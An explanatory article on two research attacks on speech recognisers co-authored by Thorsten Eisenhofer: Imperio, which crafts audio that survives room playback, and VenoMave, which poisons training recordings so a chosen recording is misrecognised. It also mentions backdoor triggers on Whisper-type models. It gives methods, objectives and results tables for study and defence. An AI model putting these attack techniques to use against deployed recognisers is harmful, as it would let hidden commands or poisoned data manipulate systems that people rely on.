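# Thorsten Eisenhofer's work on attacking speech recognition: Imperio and VenoMave

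## Speech recognition, the two kinds of attack, and Eisenhofer's part in the research

Thorsten Eisenhofer is a computer-security researcher who works on attacks against machine learning and on defences. He co-authored two attacks on speech recognisers, the programs that turn recorded speech into text. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues (2019) compute a sound, such as music with added noise, that a recogniser transcribes as a sentence the attacker chose when a loudspeaker plays it in a room. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues tamper with a small part of a recogniser's training recordings so that it later gets one particular, unaltered recording wrong.

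Both teams attacked hybrid recognisers, in which a neural network scores short slices of sound and a separate statistical model searches for the most likely sequence of words. The Imperio team used Kaldi, an open-source toolkit from Johns Hopkins University, and the VenoMave team used a much smaller recogniser of the same general design. Kaldi was an attractive target because the Amazon Echo seemed to use it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) took apart some of an Echo's firmware and found signs of Kaldi. This is why accounts of the research mention Alexa, though neither team attacked an Alexa device.

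### A spoken digit on its way to text

Suppose a person says "eight". The recording consists of 16,000 numbers per second, and the recogniser cuts them into overlapping frames, typically some tens of milliseconds long. A 20-millisecond frame holds 320 numbers. A real "eight" fills dozens of frames, but six are enough to illustrate the steps.

For each frame the recogniser first computes features. A discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the frame contains, and Kaldi takes the logarithm of the result. The VenoMave recogniser also groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as the ear perceives pitch, compresses the result with a cosine transform, and adds figures for how the features change over time (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020, preprint). The features are meant to keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another and drop the rest, such as the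 pitch of the voice or the echo of the room.

The features then go into the neural network, which labels each frame with a state, a small piece of a word. In Aghakhani and colleagues' simplified example, "eight" consists of five states, 8₁ to 8₅, and "nine" of three, 9₁ to 9₃. Their digit recogniser recognised eleven words ("one" to "nine", "zero" and "oh") and had a total of 95 states. The network therefore gives 95 scores for every frame, which behave roughly like probabilities, and six frames produce a table of six rows and 95 columns.

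The last step, decoding, turns this table into words. A hidden Markov model, the statistical half of the hybrid, holds the states that make up each word, their order, and how likely one word is to follow another. The recogniser searches the model for the best path through the table, usually with the Viterbi algorithm. At each frame, the algorithm keeps only the best path ending in each state, so it doesn't have to score every possible word sequence.

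A calculation with invented numbers shows how the search makes an attack harder. Suppose that in five of the six frames the network gives 0.8 to the right state of "eight" and 0.1 to a state of "nine", but in the fourth frame, where someone coughs, it gives 0.4 and 0.5. Ignoring the model's probabilities for moving between states, the path through "eight" scores 0.8⁵ × 0.4, about 0.13, and the path through "nine" scores 0.1⁵ × 0.5, or 0.000005. The transcript is therefore "eight" despite the bad frame. An attacker who wants "nine" has to shift the scores in most of the frames, towards states in an order the model allows. The attacker has some choice of sequence, since 9₁ 9₁ 9₂ 9₂ 9₃ 9₃ and 9₁ 9₂ 9₂ 9₂ 9₃ 9₃ both decode to "nine".

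The data used to train a hybrid recogniser pairs each recording with its text but does not mark which frame belongs to which state. Viterbi training, the usual remedy, starts by spreading the states evenly over the recording and trains a first network on that guess. This network then decodes the training data to produce a better alignment, and training continues with the new labels. This matters for VenoMave because the victim's own training run produces the frame labels, so someone who tampers with the recordings cannot set the labels directly.

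In an end-to-end recogniser, by contrast, one neural network turns sound into text, with no separate search through states. Aghakhani and colleagues chose hybrid recognisers because companies still used them in products. Companies kept using them because developers can adapt the two halves separately and the acoustic half can run on the user's device.

### Altering the input or altering the training data

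An adversarial example is an input changed so that a trained model gives a wrong output. If f is the recogniser, x the original audio and δ the added noise, the attacker looks for a δ such that f(x + δ) = y′, where y′ is a text the attacker has picked in advance. This makes the attack targeted. Causing an arbitrary mistake in a transcript is fairly easy, but it is of little use to an attacker who wants a specific command carried out, such as opening a door.

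To find δ the attacker borrows the method by which neural networks learn. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the error would change if each of the network's weights changed a little, and the training program adjusts the weights accordingly. The attacker leaves the weights alone and asks the same question about the audio. The "error" is now the gap between the network's current output and the output that would decode to y′. With ∇xᵢ for the gradient of that gap at step i and α for the step size, each round computes

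xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − α∇xᵢ

and repeats until the recogniser returns the attacker's text or the attacker gives up. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues carried this calculation back through the feature extraction too, so that it changes the waveform itself. They succeeded in up to 98% of cases, but they fed the resulting files straight into Kaldi. Imperio extends their method to sound that has crossed a room.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters part of the training data. The victim trains on it without noticing, and the finished model contains an error the attacker planned. The input at the time of the attack is clean, so a detector can't find anything in it. It is often plausible for an attacker to reach the data, because developers of speech recognisers need thousands or even millions of recordings, many take them from volunteers or open repositories, and nobody can listen to them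 all. VenoMave aims at clean-label poison, which means altered recordings in which a person still hears the words in the label.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists the two kinds of attack as evasion and targeted poisoning. It treats backdoor poisoning as a separate category. Unlike VenoMave, backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to plant a pattern in the training data and later add the same pattern to the input to cause the error.

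Imperio's attacker makes a sound to fit the weights of a finished model and needs the model to stay as it is, because retraining would change those weights. VenoMave's attacker never sees the finished model. The poison has to work in a training run that starts from random values the attacker does not know, so the attacker can only test it beforehand on surrogate models, which are trained as stand-ins. An Imperio sound contains the attacker's command, whereas VenoMave makes the model misrecognize one particular recording, and the model should still recognize the same digit from another speaker.

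### What each attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether an attack is alarming depends heavily on what its inventors grant the attacker. Researchers write this down as a threat model, which Theobald (2026), in *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, describes as a set of assumptions about attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the two attacks it looks like this:

| | Imperio | VenoMave |
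|---|---|---|
| Goal | The recogniser transcribes a prepared sound as the attacker's sentence | A recogniser trained on the poisoned data transcribes one chosen recording as the attacker's word or words |
| Knowledge | The whole recogniser with all its parameters; the room may be unknown | Varies by experiment, from the network design, training settings and training data down to none of these; always the pronunciation dictionary, never the random seed |
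| Capability | Alter a sound in advance and play it through a loudspeaker near the microphone | Add noise to a small part of the training recordings; no access to the chosen recording |

Imperio is a white-box attack, which means it assumes the attacker knows the recogniser's parameters. This is generous to the attacker, since makers of commercial recognisers do not publish their parameters. The usual defence of the assumption is that an attacker can sometimes query a closed system often enough to build a working copy and then attack the copy. Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues suggested this approach for systems such as Alexa but did not try it.

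VenoMave's attacker can work with less knowledge, and in the hardest setting has only a dataset similar to the victim's. The demanding assumption, shown in the capability row, is that someone can get the altered recordings into the victim's training set.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is the word error rate. It counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I that separate the transcript from a reference text of N words:

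word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is normally measured against what the speaker said, and a low rate means a good recogniser. For an attack, the reference is the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a good attack. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), which presents a defence against such attacks, uses the target "send secret financial report". If the recogniser returns "send secret report", one word of four is missing and the rate is 25%. If it returns nine entirely different words, the four substitutions and five insertions give a rate of 225%. Rates above 100% are common when an attack fails and most of the original text comes through.

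An average of this measure can hide how many attacks succeeded. For example, four attacks with a four-word target average 50% if two produce the sentence exactly and two substitute all four words. They also average 50% if each gets two words wrong, but then the attacker has no working sounds instead of two. The Imperio team counts only a rate of 0% as success and reports the number of successes alongside the average. The VenoMave team reports the share of attacks that produced the intended transcript in full.

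### Segmental signal-to-noise ratio

The second measure concerns the price of the attack in added noise. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio divides the audio into K short segments, compares the energy of the original sound x with the energy of the noise σ in each, and averages the results in decibels:

SNRseg = (10 / K) × Σₖ log₁₀ (Σₜ x(t)² / Σₜ σ(t)²)

Here the outer sum runs over the segments and the inner sums over the samples t in segment k. Each ten decibels correspond to a factor of ten in the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. Lower values mean more noise, and below zero the noise has more energy than the original. For example, if a loud segment with a signal energy of 100 and a quiet one with a signal energy of 1 both have a noise energy of 1, they score 20 and 0 decibels, which average to 10. A single ratio for the whole clip would be 101 to 2, or about 17 decibels, and would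 hide how noisy the quiet segment is.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the teams compute the ratio differently. For Imperio, the team computes it after applying a measured room response to both the original and the altered sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues use 16-millisecond segments over the whole file. Aghakhani and colleagues use 12.5-millisecond segments and include only the frames they altered. This is fair to the listener because most of each poisoned recording is untouched, and including those parts would make the average look better.

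### Hearing thresholds and MP3

The ratio measures energy, but a person may not hear all of that energy. In quiet, the ear has a hearing threshold for each frequency, which is high for very low and very high tones. Other sounds raise the threshold, an effect called masking. A tone of 60 decibels at 1,000 hertz, for instance, makes faint sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Masking also works across time. After a loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds before it can pick up a weak one of the same frequency, and a smaller effect occurs just before the loud sound. An MP3 encoder uses these limits to compress music. It estimates the thresholds for every short stretch of music and every frequency band, then stores what falls below them very coarsely or leaves it out.

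Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the same tables to guide attacks, hiding noise where the encoder would discard sound. The thresholds depend on the original audio, so loud, dense passages can hide more noise than silence can. Imperio and VenoMave can both run with or without limiting their noise to these thresholds. Eisenhofer's own defence also uses the thresholds, to remove hidden noise before the audio reaches the recogniser.

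"Inaudible" is too strong a word for the result, because listeners may well notice that something is wrong with the recording. In the listening test for the 2018 attack, they could not make out the hidden words. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release of October 2019, *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, uses the word in its headline but then compares the added material to random static.

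### Who did what

Eisenhofer earned his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum with the thesis *Security of machine learning systems* (2023). He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at TU Berlin and at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for data and machine-learning research. He is now tenure-track faculty at CISPA, a research centre for information security in Saarbrücken.

Eisenhofer's name is not on the 2019 preprint of Imperio, which has four authors: Lea Schönherr, Steffen Zeiler, Thorsten Holz and Dorothea Kolossa. The press release, which cites that version, credits the attacks to Kolossa's research group, Cognitive Signal Processing, to which Schönherr belonged, and the countermeasures to Holz's chair for system security, where Eisenhofer worked. A photo caption in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's magazine article of the same title (2019) likewise describes Schönherr as the doctoral student developing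 new attacks and Eisenhofer as the one developing countermeasures.

By the time Imperio appeared at the security conference ACSAC in 2020, Eisenhofer had become the second of five authors, according to the dblp page *Thorsten Eisenhofer*. On VenoMave he was second of seven in the 2020 preprint and third of seven in the version published in 2023, behind Hojjat Aghakhani of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Schönherr. He is first author on *Dompteur*, the paper about the defence. Author order is a rough guide to who contributed what, and both attacks are best credited to their teams.

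## How Imperio makes an attack survive playback in a room, and how well it worked

Schönherr and colleagues published a file-based attack on Kaldi in 2018 and left playback through a loudspeaker to future work. A file reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker computed it. In a room, the sound reaches the microphone directly and then again, later and usually weaker, as reflections from the walls, ceiling and furniture. The loudspeaker and microphone also change the sound. Together, these effects blur the added noise, which the attacker tuned sample by sample.

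Yakura and Sakuma (2018) worked on the same problem in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They attacked DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser, in a meeting room with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second clips of music. For each of the six combinations, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and picked the least noisy version that had worked every time. They report a success rate of 100% for all six combinations, but this figure results from the selection and applies only to that setup.

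Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, prepared their sounds for many simulated rooms but played them only in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes, with three or four trials per setting. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested only in simulation and acknowledged that even their best examples "do not play fully over-the-air". Their attack on Lingvo, another end-to-end recogniser, succeeded in 63 to 65% of trials in simulated rooms not used to compute the sounds, and in about 50% when they also hid the noise under hearing thresholds. Sounds computed without any simulated rooms never worked in these tests.

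### The room as a filter

Imperio describes a room by its impulse response h, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted one sharp click: the click itself, then its echoes. Any other sound amounts to a series of clicks of different heights, and the recording is the sum of all their echoes. Engineers call this operation a convolution and write it x * h:

x_h(n) = Σₘ x(m) · h(n − m), with m running from n − M + 1 to n

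Here x(m) is a sample of the sound as played, x_h(n) is a sample at the microphone, and M is the length of the filter. If a room's only echo arrived one sample late at half the height, the filter h would be (1, 0.5), and the sound (1, 2, 0) would arrive as (1, 2.5, 1). At 16,000 samples per second, a 512-sample filter covers 32 milliseconds of echoes, and an 8,192-sample filter covers about half a second.

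An attacker who knew h could include it in the calculation. But h depends on the room's size and surfaces, the people in it, and the exact positions of both devices, so in practice nobody can predict it without access to the room.

### Optimising over random rooms

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had solved a similar problem for images. A picture that fools an image classifier often stops fooling it when photographed from a different angle. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for a change that works on average over many random transformations. They computed a colour pattern for a 3D-printed turtle by averaging over random viewpoints, lighting and printing errors, and a classifier labelled the finished turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger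 change to the object.

Schönherr and colleagues replaced the viewpoints with rooms. Their objective is

x′ = argmax over x̃ of E_{h∼H} [ P(y′ | x̃ * h) ]

Imperio looks for the sound x̃ for which the recogniser gives the attacker's sentence y′ the highest average probability over room filters h drawn at random from a distribution H.

To draw a filter, their program picks ten numbers: the length, width and height of a box-shaped room, its reverberation time, and three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone. A simulator then computes the echoes, treating each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall. In the generic version of the attack, which assumes no knowledge of the target room, the rooms measure 2 to 15 metres in length and width and 2 to 5 metres in height, and the reverberation time is up to one second.

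Imperio first finds the frames of the original audio where the states of the attacker's sentence fit best. The program then picks a simulated room at random and adds the room's filter as an extra layer in front of the neural network. Changing the played sample x(m) changes the received sample x_h(n) by h(n − m) times that amount, so backpropagation can pass through this layer to the waveform. After ten gradient steps, the program picks another room. It also tests the audio in a separate simulated room, which it can pick once at the start, and stops when Kaldi returns the attacker's sentence there or after 2,000 rounds. The attacker can limit the changes to the hearing thresholds at every step.

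The stopping rule is lenient, because a finished sound has passed the check in only one simulated room. Still, constantly changing the room during the attack does seem to help. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compared new rooms at every step with a fixed pool in a similar attack on an end-to-end recogniser. In simulation, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 11% with new rooms, about 48% with a pool of 128 filters and over 80% with a pool of 32.

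Making an attack robust also takes more computing time. Imperio needed about 80 minutes for a ten-second clip with the shortest filter and four times as long with the longest, while the file-based attack of 2018 needed less than two minutes.

### Results in the laboratory

Schönherr and colleagues tested the attack in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable acoustics, placing the loudspeaker roughly three metres from the microphone. For each condition they computed 20 sounds and played each usable one five times. The table covers attacks that used speech as the original audio and did not use hearing thresholds. It gives the average word error rate and the number of sounds that produced the attacker's sentence in full.

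| Reverberation time | Filter of 512 samples | Filter of 1,024 samples | Filter of 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2%, 5 of 20 | 34.9%, 5 of 20 | 33.3%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9%, 1 of 20 | 56.4%, 2 of 20 | 42.0%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6%, 0 of 20 | 88.0%, 0 of 20 | 68.7%, 2 of 20 |
| Segmental signal-to-noise ratio | 7.6 dB | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB |

More reverberation makes the attack harder. A longer filter lowers the error rate at every reverberation time, but the longest filter adds much more noise. The team takes the error rates as confirmation that longer filters make the sounds more robust.

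The success counts are less clear. At 0.42 seconds, the longest filter has the best average, 33.3%, but only two of its 20 sounds worked. Five of 20 worked with the shortest filter, whose average is 42.2%. Even this difference could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9 to 49% for 5 of 20 and from about 1 to 32% for 2 of 20.

In some sounds the added noise pushed the waveform beyond the largest value an audio file can hold, which is called clipping. The team left these sounds out of the playback test but still reported successes out of 20, and did not state how many remained. The success rate among the sounds they played may therefore be higher than the table suggests, and the average error rate presumably covers only those sounds. If the longest filter's noisier sounds clipped more often, that would help explain why this filter has the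 best average error rate but few successes. The team also doesn't specify whether a sound counted as a success after one correct playback out of five or only after all five.

Using hearing thresholds to hide the noise made the attack weaker. With the thresholds and a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, none of the 20 sounds worked with either of the two shorter filters, and two worked with the longest. The error rates were between 63 and 70%. Success also depended on the original audio. With the shortest filter and no thresholds, speech gave five successes, music one and birdsong none, although music would be a more natural disguise than speech in many places.

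With the longest filter, moving the loudspeaker from one to six metres away affected the attack less than one might expect. The error rate generally rose with distance, but with hearing thresholds it rose more slowly beyond about two metres, and without them it fell at larger distances.

### Other rooms, and whether knowing the room helps

The team then tested the generic attack in three ordinary rooms, again with speech and the longest filter. To block the line of sight, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture room and the meeting room, and outside the office with the door open.

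| Room | Reverberation time | With line of sight | Without line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0%, 2 of 20 | 71.3%, 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3%, 1 of 20 | 62.0%, 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0%, 1 of 20 | 82.7%, 1 of 20 |

These results show that the attack can work in a room the attacker has never measured, and even from outside an open door. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0 to 25%, so the results give only a rough idea of how often the attack would work and are no basis for ranking the rooms by success rate. The error rates also contradict the simple rule from the laboratory, since the most reverberant room had the lowest error rate.

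To simulate an attacker who knows the room, the team limited the random rooms to dimensions close to the laboratory's and used a filter measured there for the check during the calculation. The match was imperfect, as the simulated ceilings were 3 to 5 metres high and the real one was about 2.8 metres. All these tests used the shortest filter. The generic attack had a lower average error rate than the room-specific one for all three kinds of audio: 42.2% against 65.0% for speech, 61.1% against 63.2% for music, and 71.7% against 84.5% for birdsong.

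The generic attack and the attack adapted to the room each produced 6 working sounds out of 60. The generic attack produced five with speech, one with music and none with birdsong, while the adapted attack produced two of each. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attacker is more likely to succeed without adapting the sound to the room, but the equal totals don't support this. A safer conclusion is that knowing the room didn't visibly increase the number of successes. If so, an attacker could skip measuring the room.

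Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite when they played their sounds in a small office, at first from 50 centimetres. With reverberation times drawn from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the error rate for the target "please open the door" was 95%, and no playback produced the sentence. When they narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the error rate fell to 75% and the success rate rose to 8.4%. They chose this range because it worked best of the several they tried in the office, which they had not measured. The recogniser, the equipment and the room all differed from Imperio's, so the two experiments don't show whether adapting to a room helps in general.

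Their work also shows the risk of testing attacks only in simulation. Across four target sentences, the sounds they had prepared for random rooms had an average error rate of 37% in simulated rooms and 95% in the office. They suspect that the simulation missed the effect of the loudspeaker and the microphone. Imperio's simulator also models only the room, yet some of its sounds worked when played aloud. This makes the playback tests, though small, the most valuable part of the Imperio experiments.

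### What people would hear

Schönherr and colleagues write that the remaining noise has no structure and that listeners cannot make out the attacker's sentence, but they did not run a listening test for Imperio. In a test of the file-based attack, whose audio did not have to survive playback in a room, 22 listeners could not make out the hidden words. They transcribed the altered speech as accurately as the original, with an error rate of 12.6% for both.

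Tests by Qin and colleagues suggest that attacks built to survive a room are much easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the sounds meant only for direct input, hardly more than the 19% for clean recordings. In a separate test, they reported noise in 83% of the sounds built for simulated rooms, compared with 6% of clean recordings, even though the team had used hearing thresholds to hide the noise. Between 32 and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, noticed something abnormal in the sounds that Yakura and Sakuma had played in their meeting room, but none could name the hidden phrase.

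Listeners will therefore probably hear noise in Imperio's audio but not understand the command. The noise could give the attack away in a quiet office, but in a lift or a shop people may ignore it as a poor recording.

### Needing only one sound that works

The Imperio team responds to the low success counts by saying that an attacker needs only one working sound. Their threat model lets the attacker compute a batch of sounds and pick the most robust one. If each sound had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 10% each, it would be 88%.

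This is a fair point about an attacker's chances, but the attacker also has to find out which sound works. Testing the sounds in the target room would require physical access, and Schönherr and colleagues criticise Yakura and Sakuma's method for requiring that. Testing them elsewhere helps only if a sound that works in one room tends to work in others. The team reports how many sounds succeeded in each room, but not whether they were the same ones. The attacker could play all 20, but at ten seconds each, that would mean more than three minutes of noisy audio next to the microphone.

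### Attacks of 2026 on newer recognisers

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, describes the attack most similar to Imperio. It is a targeted attack on Wav2Vec2, an open-source neural recogniser. It requires full knowledge of the model and uses all of its more than 700 simulated rooms at every step. Protopopov played each finished sound ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The best version produced the attacker's sentence in four playbacks out of ten, with an average word error rate of 9%. Without the room simulation, no playback succeeded and the error rate was close to 90%.

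Unlike in Imperio, the attack was more reliable when the noise was limited to what people are less likely to hear. Without this limit, the same method never succeeded. However, the limited version took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one, so the longer optimisation may explain the difference. The result was still audible as noise. Each figure comes from repeated playback of one sound, so it measures how reliable that sound was, not how often the method produces a working one.

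The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is instead untargeted, meaning that it makes the transcript wrong without choosing the new words. It alters the internal features that a pretrained speech network computes from the speech, rather than adding noise to the waveform. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features, then turns them back into speech. The attacker optimises the change on a small version of the recogniser Whisper as a surrogate, and so does not need to know the victim's model.

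Liao and colleagues played 100 English utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78% for altered recordings, compared with 7% for unaltered ones played the same way. This rate is measured against what the speaker said, so a high rate means the attack succeeded. Ten listeners heard no difference in 86% of the pairs of clean and altered recordings. The attack is much less noticeable than Imperio's, but it cannot deliver a command. The team calls the playback test preliminary because it covered few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions.

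Two attacks from 2026 also survived playback, but both are backdoors, which need a tampered model. In *GhostWord*, a trigger sound played 1.5 metres from the microphone in a small office kept a high success rate against the speech recognisers Whisper and MMS. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, a trigger played from a loudspeaker one metre away raised the word error rate to at least 80%.

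## How VenoMave poisons training data, and how well it worked

Aghakhani and colleagues explain VenoMave with the example of an attacker who wants a recogniser to transcribe a recording of someone saying "382" as "392". The attacker alters some recordings of "nine" in the training data, so that the network learns to treat sounds similar to the "eight" in that recording as parts of "nine".

### Choosing the states and the frames

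The attacker first trains an ordinary recogniser on clean data and uses it to find the frames that contain "eight" and the state of each. In the simplified example, the six frames have the states 8₁ 8₂ 8₃ 8₄ 8₄ 8₅. VenoMave then picks a sequence that decodes to "nine" and has roughly the same proportions of states as real recordings of the word. In those recordings 9₂ is three times as common as 9₁, so the attacker aims for 9₁ 9₂ 9₂ 9₂ 9₃ 9₃. When the team instead chose a random sequence in a permitted order, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 60%.

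This splits the attack into six smaller ones. The first frame has to move from 8₁ to 9₁, the second from 8₂ to 9₂, and so on. For each one, the attacker looks for training frames that already have the desired state, such as frames labelled 9₁ in recordings of "nine", and uses them as the poison. The attacker doesn't need to change any transcript, because the recordings do contain "nine".

VenoMave calculates the number of poison frames by multiplying the number of training frames with the original state by a budget r and rounding up. With r = 0.005, if 8₁ occurred in 10,000 training frames, the attacker would alter 50 frames labelled 9₁. A common state needs more poison because the training data contains more normal examples of it, which train the network to classify sounds like the target correctly.

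### Moving the poison towards the target

The attacker now has to change the poison frames so that the network places them around the target frame. All layers of the network except the last turn a frame x into a list of numbers, Φ(x). The last layer scores each state with a weighted sum of these numbers, and the network predicts the state with the highest score.

For one target frame x and its P poison frames x₁ to x_P, the attacker minimises

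L = (1 / 2M) Σₘ ‖Φₘ(x) − (1/P) Σₚ Φₘ(xₚ)‖² / ‖Φₘ(x)‖²

Here M is the number of surrogate models and Φₘ belongs to surrogate m. The loss measures how far the average of the poison frames lies from the target frame, relative to the size of the target's numbers. If a single surrogate turned the target frame into (3, 4) and the poison frames averaged (3, 3), the squared distance would be 1 and the squared size 25, so the loss would be half of 1/25, or 0.02. The attacker lowers the loss by gradient descent on the waveform of the poisoned recordings.

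The average is enough because the last layer is linear. Suppose it scores one poison frame 2 points higher for 9₁ than for 8₁, and another 4 points higher. A frame exactly halfway between them then scores 3 points higher for 9₁. The same reasoning applies to every weighted average of the poison frames, and the set of these averages is called their convex hull. If the network learns to label all the poison frames 9₁, it must also label every frame in their convex hull 9₁, including the target.

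This guarantee applies only to the network that computed Φ. Earlier poisoning attacks on image classifiers mostly assumed that the victim freezes an already trained network and trains only a new last layer. Φ then stays the same, so poison that surrounds the target still surrounds it after training. In VenoMave, the victim trains the whole recogniser from scratch on the poisoned data, which changes Φ. The new network may learn to separate the poison from the target, and the team found in preliminary experiments that the older approach did not work in this setting.

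VenoMave works in rounds. In each round the attacker trains new surrogates from scratch on the current poisoned data, adjusts the poison to suit them, and then trains a test recogniser to see whether the attack works. The attacker stops after the first success or after 20 rounds. The attacker hopes the poison will eventually need no further adjustment when the network changes. The success rate rose from 43.3% with one surrogate to 86.7% with eight. An attack with eight took a little over three hours on average.

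### Results on digits and single words

Most of the experiments use TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. For each single-digit trial, the team randomly picked a test recording and a wrong digit. The larger dataset, Speech Commands, contains 105,829 recordings of single words from a vocabulary of 35.

| Test | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, attacker knows the network design, training settings and data | 26 of 30 | 86.7% |
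| One digit, attacker doesn't know the design or settings (three victim networks) | 25 or 26 of 30 | 83.3–86.7% |
| One digit, attacker also knows only half of the victim's clean data | 24 of 30 | 80.0% |
| One digit, attacker knows none of the victim's clean data | 26 of 30 | 86.7% |
| Two digits | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Three digits | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Four digits | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| One word from Speech Commands | 11 of 15 | 73.3% |

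Knowing less about the victim hardly reduced the attacker's success. The attack succeeded slightly more often when the attacker knew none of the victim's clean data than when the attacker knew half of it. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest this happened because the victim in the half-known case trained on twice as many speakers, so more clean recordings counteracted the same poison. However, the difference is only two attacks out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval for 26 successes in 30 runs from about 69 to 96%.

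In the tests with several digits, the attacker had to replace every digit in the recording. If each replacement independently had an 86.7% chance of success, the attack would succeed 75, 65 and 56% of the time for two, three and four digits, which is close to what the team found. Longer targets seem to be harder mainly because there are more chances to fail.

The poisoned recognisers still worked well on other recordings. In the main experiment, the word error rate on TIDIGITS rose from 1.2% to about 2.2%. The increase was the same with 6 seconds of poisoned audio as with 49, so the poison may not have caused it. With the largest of the digit networks, the error rate did not rise.

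### How much data the attacker has to alter

Aghakhani and colleagues state that they poisoned 0.17% of the TIDIGITS training data, measured by audio time (25.44 of 15,254 seconds). They altered frames in about 388 samples, changing an average of 66 milliseconds in each. If each sample is a separate recording, they tampered with 4.5% of the 8,623 recordings.

On Speech Commands, each attack alters about 1,400 recordings but only 0.14% of the total audio time. The training recordings last about a second each, so this is roughly 1.7% of them. The number of recordings is the more useful figure for an attacker who contributes to a public collection, because each altered recording has to get into the training set.

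### One recording, fed in directly or played in a room

VenoMave targets one particular recording, but the team's opening example is a recogniser that transcribes a command such as "open the door" when the user says something else. This would require the attack to work on live speech, which varies each time a person says the same word. The team does not report testing VenoMave on a new recording of the same digit by the same speaker.

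On the rest of the test set, recordings containing the digit that the attacker wanted to replace produced 95 errors on average, compared with 111 for recordings containing digits not involved in the attack. The poison evidently didn't make the recogniser worse at that digit in general. These counts are the closest evidence on what would happen if the same person said the digit again, but they combine all speakers, so we can't tell from them. For now, the safest assumption is that the attacker needs the exact recording in advance and a way to play it to the recogniser.

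The attack often works when the recording is played through a loudspeaker. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this in a 3.7 by 3.4 metre room, with a small loudspeaker about 2.3 metres from an iPhone. The attack succeeded for 73.3% of the TIDIGITS recordings, compared with 86.7% when they fed the files in directly. For Speech Commands, the rate fell from 73.3% to 33.3%, or 5 of 15. In three simulated rooms, it ranged from 33 to 73% for TIDIGITS and from 20 to 60% for Speech Commands, and it usually fell as reverberation increased.

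The team had not prepared the poison for any room, whereas Imperio has to optimise its sounds over many simulated rooms. The difference is probably because VenoMave plays ordinary speech, which has no finely tuned noise for echoes to blur. The comparison is loose, though, because Imperio had to make a much larger recogniser output whole sentences.

### Small vocabularies and a different kind of recogniser

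The two recognisers had vocabularies of only 11 and 35 words, a limit that Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that poisoning is still a threat worth taking seriously because the attack worked on both TIDIGITS and Speech Commands, which is ten times larger. They leave larger datasets to future work.

The reply is reasonable, but only the amount of data grew tenfold, while the vocabulary tripled. The attack on Speech Commands also used a poison budget four times as high. A recogniser for everyday speech has to distinguish thousands of words, many of which share sounds, and the experiments don't show how much poison an attack on one would need.

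The team also trained an end-to-end recogniser for single words on the poisoned Speech Commands data. It had 4.5 million parameters, about 17 times as many as the hybrid victim. They tried only the 11 attacks that had already succeeded, and four of these worked. This is notable because the poison was made for a different design, and an end-to-end recogniser has no states for the attacker to target. With so few cases, the true transfer rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

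### What the listening test shows about manual checks

VenoMave's threat model sets no limit on the added noise, so a poisoned recording could in principle sound like a different word. To check this, the team asked 23 English speakers to transcribe poisoned recordings from 12 successful attacks. The listeners transcribed 87.1% of the recordings as the original words, and 85.0% when the team had limited the noise to 30 decibels above the hearing thresholds. Most of the recordings are therefore clean-label poison, meaning they still sound like the words they are labeled with.

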